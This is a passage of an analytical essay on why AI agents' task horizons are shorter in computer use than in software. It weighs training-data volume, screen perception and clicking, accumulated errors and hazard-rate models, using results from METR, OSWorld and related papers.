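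METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement, so even these small gains represent many hours of work. By that estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 24 hours of expert work. This fits its long horizon on other checkable software tasks, and GPT-5's failure fits its horizon of about three hours. METR considers the 16-hour estimate very uncertain, and later improvements may take people longer than earlier ones did. The speedrun is therefore weak evidence against the checkability explanation.

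The speedrun does show a limit of automatic scores. People spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. Timing a run can reveal a bad idea only after someone has tried it, and it doesn't provide a better one. The maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were not very original.

### How much each cause could explain

Missing checks, unfamiliar projects and timing newcomers could each shorten horizons severalfold. If human review cuts a horizon eightfold, as in the example above, and insiders work five times as fast as newcomers, the two effects multiply to a factor of 40, more than Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI. But the effects probably overlap. When a maintainer rejects code for ignoring a project's conventions, the fault comes from missing local knowledge, but an automatic test that covered those conventions would also have caught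 it.

Missing checks have the most direct evidence of these causes, because human reviewers rejected the same code that had passed automatic tests. The evidence for local context comes mostly from comparing how fast different people work. These comparisons show that a horizon depends on whose speed is used to measure it, but they don't measure how often agents fail because they lack context. Ambiguous requests matter least if Naam's adjustment is about right. An experiment could separate the causes by giving agents the same real tasks with and without a full set of tests, and with and without notes from an experienced colleague.

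## Does the amount of training data explain the gap?

The training-data hypothesis holds that horizons are longer where people have left more records of the whole activity, including its intermediate steps. Mathematics and software exist largely as text, and people have published enormous amounts of both, but hardly anyone publishes a full record of the clicks they make in tasks such as filing an expense claim. The hypothesis explains well why computer use started so far behind. It explains later progress less well, because adding recordings in bulk has lengthened horizons only a little. It also fits driving poorly, because driving has vast, complete records but its horizon grows slowly.

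### Records of results and records of actions

Training data can record results, such as finished documents, programs or proofs, or actions, such as clicks, keystrokes or steering movements. For a model that writes text, a record of the result is nearly a record of the actions too, because the model acts by writing words. Each line of a worked solution is an example of what it could write next. A finished spreadsheet is much less useful to a computer-use agent, because it shows what the user produced but not which menus the user opened or what the screen looked like before each click.

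Manuals and tutorials fill part of this gap by describing the actions in words. Computer-use agents usually start as models trained on text and images, including many such instructions, and are only later trained on recorded clicks.

Text also leaves out steps. Published code seldom shows which files its author opened while looking for a bug, and a published proof omits the failed attempts. Yet coding agents now search files and run tests on tasks that would take a person many hours, so human records of the whole process can't be the only source of that ability. Much of the rest probably comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and produces its own record of the steps.

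### How much data each field has

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compared fields by converting their data into time. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train current vision-language models. He cites a post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence for the conversion, but doesn't show the steps. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a person would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. Some of that time would go to viewing images, so the implied number of words is lower.

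Goldberg compared this with about one year of robot demonstrations, the largest collection reported at the time. In these demonstrations, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the video and the position of every joint. He concluded that robots would need 100,000 years to catch up at the current rate. That assumes the rate stays the same, but companies can increase it by buying more robots.

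Reading time also understates how much work went into a text. An hour of recorded work takes an hour to watch, but a page of mathematics that takes ten minutes to read may have taken its author a month. But Goldberg's total covers every subject, and mathematics is only a small part of it.

For computer use, *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of experts doing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs, with every click and keystroke logged. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of YouTube tutorial videos, which have no such logs. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes far larger collections of both kinds, though the figures are the company's own.

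| Records | Amount | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for vision-language models (Goldberg) | – | about 100,000 |
| All videos on YouTube (Goldberg) | – | about 35,000 |
| Screen recordings without logged actions (Standard Intelligence) | 11 million hours | about 1,250 |
| Screen recordings labelled by contractors (Standard Intelligence) | 40,000 hours | 4.6 |
| Largest set of robot demonstrations in 2025 (Goldberg) | – | about 1 |
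| Tutorial videos after filtering (Lu and colleagues) | 7,377 hours | 0.8 |
| Expert recordings with logged actions (Nayak and colleagues) | 55 hours | 0.006 |

There is about 20,000 times as much text as there is data in even the largest labelled set of screen recordings. Task horizons are only about 50 times longer in software than in computer use, so if data volume affects the horizon, its effect must be weak.

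Some published comparisons of training data in hours are misleading. Nayak and colleagues put the largest earlier open collection, ScaleCUA, at less than 20 hours. But ScaleCUA consists of 2 million separate screenshots, which they count as frames of video at 30 frames a second. In the recordings that Lu and colleagues kept for testing, users made about one action every four seconds. At that pace, ScaleCUA covers about 2,200 hours of work if each screenshot goes with one action.

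Records of real computer use are scarce partly because they are private. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) draws on screenshots from 20 people's phones over four weeks. The screenshots cover 1,837 hours, 33 times as long as Nayak and colleagues' recordings. The researchers needed approval from Stanford's ethics board and had to keep the work on secure servers.

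### Human demonstrations

The most direct way to get action data is to pay people to do tasks while software logs each action and what the screen showed before it. Developers then train a model to predict the person's next action. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes AgentNet, a public collection of about 22,500 such demonstrations.

A log records what a person clicked but not why. *OpenCUA* therefore used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the screens before and after each step and write a reason for the action. Claude also marked wrong or redundant steps, and *OpenCUA* did not train on those.

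Such additions can matter more than the recordings. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), training on human demonstrations alone raised a model's score from 14.9 to 17.2. The researchers then had a stronger model suggest nine alternative actions for each recorded step, along with its reasoning. The score rose to 36.0 with no additional human recordings.

Training on human data can even make a model worse. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS 7B, which could already operate a computer, on the human recordings in AgentNet, and its OSWorld score fell from 26.3% to between 8 and 10%. They attribute the fall to simple tasks, mostly in a single program, and to annotators' errors. But *OpenCUA* reports a score of 28.1% for a model of the same size, trained on human demonstrations together with written reasons and a large amount of general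 material. The two projects started from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the fall came largely from how Jung and colleagues used the recordings.

### Inferring actions from video

Screen recordings without logs are much more plentiful, and an inverse dynamics model can supply the missing actions. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes this as a model that predicts an action from the screens immediately before and after it. If a "K" appears in a text box, the user probably pressed the K key. Copying is harder to detect, because nothing visible happens until the user pastes. Standard Intelligence's version therefore also uses later frames to label actions.

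Lu and colleagues trained one model to find the actions in a video and another to work out the details, such as where the user clicked. On new tutorials, the first model found about 70% of the actions. The second got the details right in 66% of the 500 predictions checked. These rates imply that fewer than half of the actions in a video are recorded correctly in the training data. The first model did worst on single key presses, finding only 8% of them in a test on logged recordings, so most keyboard shortcuts are missing from the training data.

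Even these incomplete records helped. Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on none, half or all of the video data, then gave each the same training on human demonstrations.

| Video data | Score on OSWorld-Verified | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 9 seconds |
| Half | 13.3% | 14 seconds |
| All (about 1.5 million actions) | 15.7% | 17 seconds |

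If we again assume two-minute tasks and a slope of 0.6, all the video doubled the horizon, but the second half lengthened it by only about a quarter. If every further doubling of the data lengthened the horizon by another quarter, a fiftyfold increase in the horizon would take more than 100,000 times as much video, which is more than YouTube contains. This extrapolation is very rough, since the gain from the second half is no larger than chance variation on 369 tasks. But it casts doubt on whether a small model could close the gap by training on more tutorials.

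Standard Intelligence is trying a much larger volume of data. It trained an inverse dynamics model on its 40,000 labelled hours, used the model to label the 11 million hours, and trained an agent on part of the result. On its internal tests, inferred labels worked better than contractors' labels for mouse control and operating programs, but typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the inferred labels. The company gives no OSWorld score for the agent, so the agent is hard to compare with other systems.

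### Synthetic trajectories

A third method replaces the human operator with an AI model. Jung and colleagues put real spreadsheets and presentations on simulated desktops and had the model Kimi-K2.5 propose tasks for them. For part of the data, it listed the conditions each task depended on, such as a file named Q3.xlsx being on the desktop. The same model, given a different prompt, checked these conditions and proposed a new task if any condition was not met. Kimi-K2.5 then carried out the tasks while software recorded the screens and actions.

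Training on 93,000 of these recorded attempts, or trajectories, raised UI-TARS 7B's OSWorld score from 26.3% to 45.0%, which makes its horizon about 2.6 times as long. Some of the desktops came from OSWorld's own starting files, so the training was partly tailored to the test. Kimi-K2.5 is a stronger model than UI-TARS, so the experiment mainly shows that a weak model can copy a better one, and it can't explain how the best models acquired their skill.

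Adding training data brings diminishing returns here too. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a model's OSWorld score rose from 0.93% to 5.14% with the first 300 synthetic trajectories, but only to 7.94% with 1,000. *OS-Wizard* (2026) found the same pattern on ScienceBoard, a test of specialised software, using models of different sizes. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, largely stopped improving before it reached the full dataset. With all the data, a model with 27 billion parameters scored 13.8 percentage points higher than one with 9 billion. The gain from a given set of data therefore depends heavily on the model.

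### Driving and self-play

Driving has the complete records that computer use lacks. A car can log what its cameras see together with every movement of the wheel and pedals, and fleets do so on a huge scale. Yet in METR's comparison, driving's horizon doubled only about every 20 months, when it should have improved fastest if the volume of such records determined the rate of improvement.

Ordinary driving seems to need little driving-specific data. Standard Intelligence reports that its screen-trained model could steer a car around a block in San Francisco after training on less than an hour of driving data. Millions of additional miles of data matter mainly for handling rare events on the road.

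AlphaZero poses the opposite problem for the hypothesis, since it became superhuman at chess without training on any human games. The hypothesis could still hold if training data included all useful experience, whether people or machines produced it. But it would then be largely the same as the RL explanation, because RL is a way of producing experience.

*Qwen-CUA* shows how closely training data and RL are connected. The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks and collected human recordings of long workflows, including work in the 3D program Blender. It collected the recordings because an agent is unlikely to discover specialist knowledge by trial and error when it learns only whether it succeeded at the end. The team used each trained model to find weak areas, then collected new recordings and adjusted the RL tasks for the next round. In the last round, RL raised the score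 on held-out tasks only from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. The model therefore had most of its ability before that final RL, but earlier rounds of RL had helped shape the data that produced it.

### Rare situations and long tasks

Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, has a lot of data about one narrow activity. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of operation. If the 22 years are running time, they sorted about 500 packages an hour. They drop a package a few times an hour, which would be a good error rate, below 1%. But a robot would learn little about folding a towel from these recordings.

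Variety matters more as tasks get longer because a longer task is more likely to include an unusual event. Suppose office work includes 1,000 kinds of unusual event, such as an expired password or a locked file, and each occurs about once in 1,000 working hours. Some unusual event then occurs about once an hour, so a two-minute task has a 3% chance of including one, while a 96-minute task has an 80% chance.

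Suppose that an agent fails whenever it meets a kind of event missing from its training data. With 55 hours of recordings, the data cover about 5% of the kinds, and the agent's 50% horizon is 44 minutes. With 3,000 hours, they cover 95%, and the horizon is about 14 hours. Another 3,000 hours without any unusual events would not lengthen the horizon. Real events differ greatly in frequency, so ordinary recordings would soon repeat the common ones and still miss the rarest.

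Experiments so far provide only weak evidence that more varied training data helps. Jung and colleagues drew several training sets from the same pool of about 112,000 trajectories and trained on each for equally long. Balancing the set across combinations of programs gave a score of 30.9%, compared with 27.3% without balancing. Balancing it across types of action instead lowered the score to 24.9%. Differences this small could be due to chance. In *ANCHOR*, adding 600 trajectories from Windows raised the score on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu Linux, from 7.94% to 9.95%. Per trajectory, they helped almost as much as the last 700 from Ubuntu had.

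Recordings are scarcest for long tasks. Nayak and colleagues' 10,000 demonstrations last 20 seconds on average. Jung and colleagues' trajectories average about 30 steps, and in a sample they analysed, 74% involved a single program and fewer than 1% involved four or more. Training on such short recordings exposes an agent to many of the individual actions that an OSWorld 2.0 task requires, but rarely to a whole task of that length.

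The Qwen team tried to fill this gap by building long tasks from connected phases. A program checks the computer's state at the end of each phase, and the next phase starts from that state. Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, compared with 2.5% for the team's Qwen3.7. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the score rose from 73.3% to 86.2%. At a slope of 0.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold on the long tasks and less than threefold on the short ones. One would expect this if long records had been the main shortage. But the team also expanded RL and let the agent keep more screenshots in view, and either change could have helped most on long tasks.

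## Is seeing and clicking the bottleneck in computer use?

Poor vision and inaccurate clicking probably explain only part of the gap between computer-use and coding agents. A computer-use agent has to find the right button in a picture of the screen and click it, whereas a coding agent works in text. In early 2025, software horizons were at least 50 times as long as computer-use horizons, and clicking errors could have accounted for a factor of about 11 at most. Agents have since become much better at clicking. Experiments in which they do the same tasks with and without the screen suggest that using the screen now shortens their horizons by a factor of about two.

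### One cycle of a screenshot-based agent

Suppose an agent has to submit an expense claim and has just received a screenshot of the form. The model locates the relevant parts, such as the amount field and the "Submit" button, and decides what to do next. It then writes an action, for example a left click 1,412 pixels from the left edge and 880 from the top. The software that runs the agent performs the click and waits for the screen to respond (3 seconds in the OSWorld 2.0 experiments), and the cycle starts again with a new screenshot.

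*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for the model's part in this cycle:

aₜ ~ π(· | I, hₜ, oₜ, Rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action aₜ, partly at random. Its choice also depends on the instruction I, the current screenshot oₜ, a short history hₜ of recent screenshots and actions, and any older steps Rₜ that the agent retrieves from a memory store. The history must be short because images take up a lot of the model's input. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) drops its ten oldest screenshots whenever it has collected twenty. It keeps the text, so it loses only what it did not write down about those screens.

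Perception can fail in several places, including grounding, which means linking an intended action to the right place on the screen. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, an icon 20 pixels wide and high fills about 0.02% of the image. A click aimed at its centre misses if it lands more than 10 pixels to the left or right, about half a percent of the screen's width.

An agent can also click its intended target and still misread the situation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the effect of a click depends on which window is active, how the windows are arranged, whether a notification has just appeared, and settings that the screen doesn't show. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) tested models with multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications. The models could usually tell what a button or menu was for, but struggled to recognise what state the system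 was in and whether a task was finished.

### Kwa's guess and a reply

When Thomas Kwa first posted his chart comparing fields in 2025, the horizon for OSWorld was about 100 times shorter than those for the other fields, including video understanding. He guessed that models were good at taking in information from a long context but bad at acting coherently. A commenter replied that poor vision and mouse control were the more likely cause.

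Both guesses fit a low score on OSWorld, but they imply different results on other tasks. An agent that acts incoherently should fail at any long series of connected actions, whatever the interface. METR's software tasks require such series, yet the longest horizon on them was already about 100 minutes. Incoherent action alone therefore can't explain why computer use was so far behind software.

If the commenter was right, agents should do much better on the same work when they don't need the screen. The commenter also expected models to do fairly well on self-contained one-hour jobs that need no vision. This was correct for software, but models still do badly on some text-only work that depends on judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

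### Click errors in the original OSWorld

The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. METR mentioned this finding as a possible reason for the short horizon.

The best system of spring 2025 failed 57.5% of the tasks. As a rough calculation, suppose that clicking errors alone caused three quarters of those failures. Perfect clicking would then have raised the score from 42.5% to 86%. At a slope of 0.6, the computer-use horizon would have been about 15 minutes instead of 1.3, or 11 times as long. The software horizon of 100 minutes would still have been about seven times longer.

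This estimate probably overstates the role of perception. An attempt with a bad click may contain other mistakes that would have made it fail anyway, and an agent with a poor plan will also click in the wrong places. The 550 failures also came from early agents, the best of which completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, and the systems of 2025 presumably clicked more accurately.

The estimated effect of perfect clicking depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.53, the value that fits Claude Opus 4.8's scores on both versions of OSWorld, perfect clicking would have made the horizon 15 times as long. With a slope of 0.3, it would have made the horizon more than 100 times as long, enough to close the whole gap, but a slope that gentle is hard to reconcile with those scores.

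### How clicking improved

According to Aggarwal and Welleck, agents two years ago needed help to click precisely. For some, software drew labels over the buttons in each screenshot, so the model could name a label instead of a position. Others used a second model, trained only for grounding, to find the target. Today a single general model writes the coordinates of its click as ordinary text.

Developers could train this skill cheaply because the software that draws a button also records its name and position. A program can use those records to produce many screenshots labeled with the correct place to click. Grounding resembles contest mathematics in that every exercise comes with an answer a program can check.

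The same skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar displays. Aggarwal and Welleck connected an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash models to a viewer for three-dimensional scans of rooms. In one competition, the agent had to find and click on parts such as the handle that opens a particular drawer. It won with a score of 25.9 out of 100, against 21.5 for the runner-up, so the task is still hard. Specialised models inside the viewer turned the agent's clicks into exact outlines, so the score doesn't measure only how accurately it clicked.

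OSWorld scores support the same conclusion. The best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks in the original study, while Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the revised ones. Better clicking explains only part of this rise. Agents can solve many of the tasks partly with scripts, and Epoch AI notes that about 8% are deliberately impossible, which an agent passes by saying they can't be done.

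Still, the newer score limits how often agents can be making serious clicking errors. An OSWorld task takes an agent about 30 steps, so an agent that completes 83.5% of tasks can make a fatal error of any kind in only about 0.6% of its steps, on average. This rate excludes bad clicks that the agent notices and corrects. Over 300 steps, however, even a 0.6% error rate would ruin five attempts out of six. A high score on short tasks therefore doesn't rule out clicking as the problem on long ones.

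### Web pages as text

Aiming at pixels mattered much less in WebArena, because agents could read the structure of each web page as text. Yet in 2025 METR found a horizon there about 50 times shorter than in mathematics and software, similar to the one for OSWorld. METR acknowledged that inaccurate clicks might not explain this result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that the best early GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

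If vision had been the main obstacle, WebArena's horizon should have been much longer than OSWorld's. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, and METR had only overall scores for both, so either horizon could be wrong by a large factor. An agent that reads a website as text also still has to find the right page and check whether its last action worked, and a cluttered page can have one useful line among thousands. WebArena is therefore good evidence that something besides vision held agents back in 2025, but it doesn't show that vision was unimportant.

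### Questions about long videos

The video results lent some support to the first half of Kwa's guess, that models take in long inputs well. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend, METR estimated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

That figure is not comparable with a horizon in software. If the typical short video lasts one minute and the typical long one 45, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.14 each time the video length doubles, well under the 0.25 that METR requires. A person can also answer a question about an hour-long video in much less than an hour by skipping through it.

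METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was masking an effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of each video contain the answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, a drop small enough to be consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more reasoning steps than one about a short video.

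These results show that models in 2025 could extract a lot of information from images. They are weak evidence about clicking, because a model can recognise that someone in a video opens a red door without being able to locate the door handle to within ten pixels. Each question also takes only one response, whereas an agent using a computer must act, look at the result and act again.

### The same tasks with and without the screen

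The most direct test is to give agents the same tasks through two interfaces. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Some agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. Others used a set of text commands for each application, such as one that adds a page to a diagram. Both groups had the same instructions, starting files and scoring programs.

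| Model | Tasks completed by screen | Tasks completed by command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

All three models tested with both the screen and commands did about twice as well with the screen. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the scoring programs checked, so this result is not evidence that screens are easier for models in general. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, agents could add chapter labels to a recording through the screen, but not reliably through commands.

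Zhou and colleagues therefore had an AI agent repair the commands until they covered every condition, which raised GPT-5.5's score from 48.2% to 69.3%. That agent used the scoring programs to make the repairs, so ordinary users could not expect commands this well suited to their tasks. However, the agents being tested were not allowed to write their own programs or edit files directly, as coding agents normally can, and they might have scored higher if they had been.

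If the screen alone caused a fiftyfold gap in horizons, then at a slope of 0.6, removing it should raise the success rate from GPT-5.4's 59.1% to about 98%. The best score without the screen was 69.3%, from a newer model with commands tailored to the tests. That difference corresponds to a horizon only 1.7 times as long.

The failures suggest a similar figure. Zhou and colleagues took 80 failed attempts in which GPT-5.4 worked through the screen and sorted them by main cause. In 38.7%, the agent did not find or correctly use the right menu, tab or setting. In the other 61.3%, it carried out the procedure wrongly, for example by doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early. If perfect vision had prevented every failure of the first kind, the success rate would have risen to 75% and the horizon would have been 2.3 times as long. The researchers warn that the two kinds often occur together,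 so some of the procedural failures may also have begun with a misread screen.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the agent failed because it did not know the procedures. For 176 tasks, they added step-by-step directions that named the menus to open and the buttons to press. The success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or about one extra task. The average time per task fell from 397 to 315 seconds, so the directions saved some searching. Most of the failures must therefore have come from carrying out the steps, which includes both finding each control and keeping track of what has already been done.

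### Other comparisons of screens and tools

*MCPWorld* (2025) tested agents that used the screen, MCP (a standard that lets a model call a program's functions directly), or both. Agents completed 70.65% of the tasks with the screen alone, 53.23% with MCP alone and 75.12% with both. At a slope of 0.6, adding MCP to the screen lengthened the horizon by a factor of only 1.3.

The disadvantage of the screen grew on harder tasks, though. From the simplest tasks to the most complex, success fell by 55% with the screen alone, by 23% with function calls alone and by 39% with both. This is partly because *MCPWorld* measured complexity by the number of screen actions a task requires, and one function call can replace many of them. But commands can also replace many screen actions in real work. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, agents had to draw a four-page diagram. Agents using commands created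 the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while agents using the screen reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a larger advantage for commands on 45 phone tasks. Agents using text commands had success rates 27 to 47 percentage points higher than agents using the screen, and took about half as many steps. However, the researchers had chosen the tasks to favour commands. The agents using the screen also ran on small open models, while the best agent using commands ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so part of the difference comes from the models. On tasks that involved several apps, no agent using the screen succeeded more than 11% of the time. The researchers suspect that these agents lost track of information because they saw only one screenshot at each step, which would be a problem with memory more than with seeing.

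Aggarwal and Welleck compared clicking with text commands, using the same model for both, on samples from four competitions that involved navigation or marking objects in images. Scores differed by at most four points, and clicking did better in two of the four. Because the model had to interpret images in both versions, the comparison isolates the effect of operating buttons, which was close to zero. They also cite a NeoCognition benchmark on which the strongest agents do at least as well through the screen as through direct function calls. Aggarwal and Welleck argue for screen-based agents, but their measurements are consistent with the small differences found in the other experiments.

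### Failures on long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long tasks, where clicking errors could ruin the result even if they are rare in short tasks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators inspected the agents' attempts and concluded that basic screen control and coding were not the main problem. Agents usually carried out single actions well, but they lost track of requirements, missed new messages or submitted work without checking it. This conclusion is a qualitative judgment, and OSWorld 2.0 does not count how many failures involved a bad click.

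How the agents work provides some firmer evidence that seeing and clicking are not the main bottleneck. OSWorld 2.0 allows code as well as clicks, and GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, direct function calls and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly 37% of its work that way and roughly 37% through the screen. If the screen were the main obstacle, GPT-5.5 should have gained a lot by avoiding it, but it completed only 13% of the tasks, compared with 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided this mistake by staying closer to the visible program. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

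XLANG Lab also marked the 45 tasks that require visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. GPT-5.5's partial score on these tasks was 51.2%, slightly above its average of 49.5% for the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, about five points below its average. The need for precision therefore seems to lower Claude's score a little without lowering GPT-5.5's, although the marked tasks may be easier in other respects.

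Some failures on OSWorld 2.0 are still failures of perception. When agents rebuilt a support bracket from its drawing, they read the dimensions but produced a plausible part with the wrong geometry. When they edited videos, they judged the result from a few still frames and missed the timing of the transitions. Agents also clicked where a moving pop-up had been a moment earlier, but that failure came from the delay between seeing and acting. More accurate clicking would not have prevented any of these failures.

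### How much of the gap perception can explain

The estimates so far are easiest to compare as the factor by which fixing each problem would lengthen the agent's horizon. All assume a slope of 0.6.

| Comparison | Success rate | Horizon longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Best OSWorld system of spring 2025, without three quarters of its failures | 42.5% to 86% | 11 |
| *MCPWorld*, function calls added to the screen | 70.65% to 75.12% | 1.3 |
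| Zhou and colleagues, repaired commands instead of the screen | 59.1% to 69.3% | 1.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, no failures to find or use a control | 59.1% to 75% | 2.3 |

In 2025, clicking errors could explain at most a factor of about 11 in the gap between software and computer use, and the short horizon on WebArena suggests that the true factor was lower. Even without that full factor of 11, the software horizon would still have been about seven times as long.

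For 2026, a factor of about two is more likely. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.8's mid-2026 computer-use horizon of 20 minutes by 2.3, the largest of the newer estimates, gives 46 minutes. The horizon in software was about 16 hours, or 21 times as long. With a gentler slope of 0.3, the estimates of 1.7 and 2.3 would rise to 2.8 and 5.4. The effect could also be larger on long tasks, since *MCPWorld* found that the disadvantage of using the screen increased with complexity, and none of these experiments gave agents hours of office work through both interfaces.

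## How do accumulated errors and strict reliability requirements shorten horizons?

Small errors add up over a long task, so an agent's horizon in human time depends on how many steps it takes per minute of human work and how many of its errors it can undo. Both factors probably favour mathematics and software over computer use, though nobody has measured by how much. Requiring a higher success rate shortens horizons in every field, so it widens the gap mainly where one field has to meet a stricter standard than another.

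### The constant-hazard model

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is

p = qⁿ

With q at 99%, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, half of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. Solving for n gives the longest task the agent completes with probability p, which is ln p / ln q steps. Dividing this by the same expression for p = 0.5 removes q:

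horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5

The conversion is therefore the same for every agent, however reliable it is.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 5 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (1/69) | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 (1/693) | 83 seconds |

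*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this model to METR's software tasks, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute. Under this assumption, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent therefore has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. METR also assumed a constant hazard rate when it converted driving data into horizons.

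Under this model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that once accuracy per step is high, a slight improvement lengthens the horizon a great deal. Under the formula, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693.

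### How well a constant hazard fits

METR's logistic curve has an adjustable slope, while the constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, the hazard rate. At METR's default slope of 0.6, the logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon, while the constant-hazard curve puts it at a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, between the two predictions. In 2025 Ord found that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well.

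Hamilton (2026) then tried a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

p = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here t is the task's length in human time and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against his constant-hazard model.

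Hamilton's results do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one, however. Each fitted better for seven models, and the logistic curve was slightly ahead overall. The curves nearly agree around 50% success but differ greatly at high success rates. This table gives the horizon as a share of the 50% horizon:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
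|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/200 | 1/1,200 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/2,900 | 1/54,000 |

Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Testing which curve is right would require many easy tasks, because agents rarely fail them. Hamilton estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 tasks might be necessary if the failure rate is about 0.01%. Nobody can therefore say with any confidence how long tasks can get before an agent's success rate falls below 99%.

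Nguyen and Fithian's models, which bend the logistic curve to follow the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, give the best predictions on METR's current data. They found that a logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems was more accurate than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. None of their four main models used a constant hazard or a Weibull curve.

OpenAI's internal records don't fit a constant hazard well. In October 2026, the agents succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, the rate for tasks twice as long would be 46% squared, or 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%.

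### Why a falling curve is hard to interpret

A hazard may seem to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes. The agent completes 72% of 10-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, that rate would imply 4% success on 100-minute tasks, but the agent completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

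Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the leading models in METR's two data releases, the median estimates imply that succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task of only 1 hour 19 minutes to 1 hour 26 minutes. Taken at face value, this means that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

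This result assumes, among other things Zhao could not check, that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer release, the result also disappears for tasks whose human times METR measured rather than estimated. And since METR never tested one task at several lengths, each minute of a long task may just be harder than each minute of a short one. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the beginning of a task and then on increasingly long parts of it.

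### Failure rates per step in OSWorld

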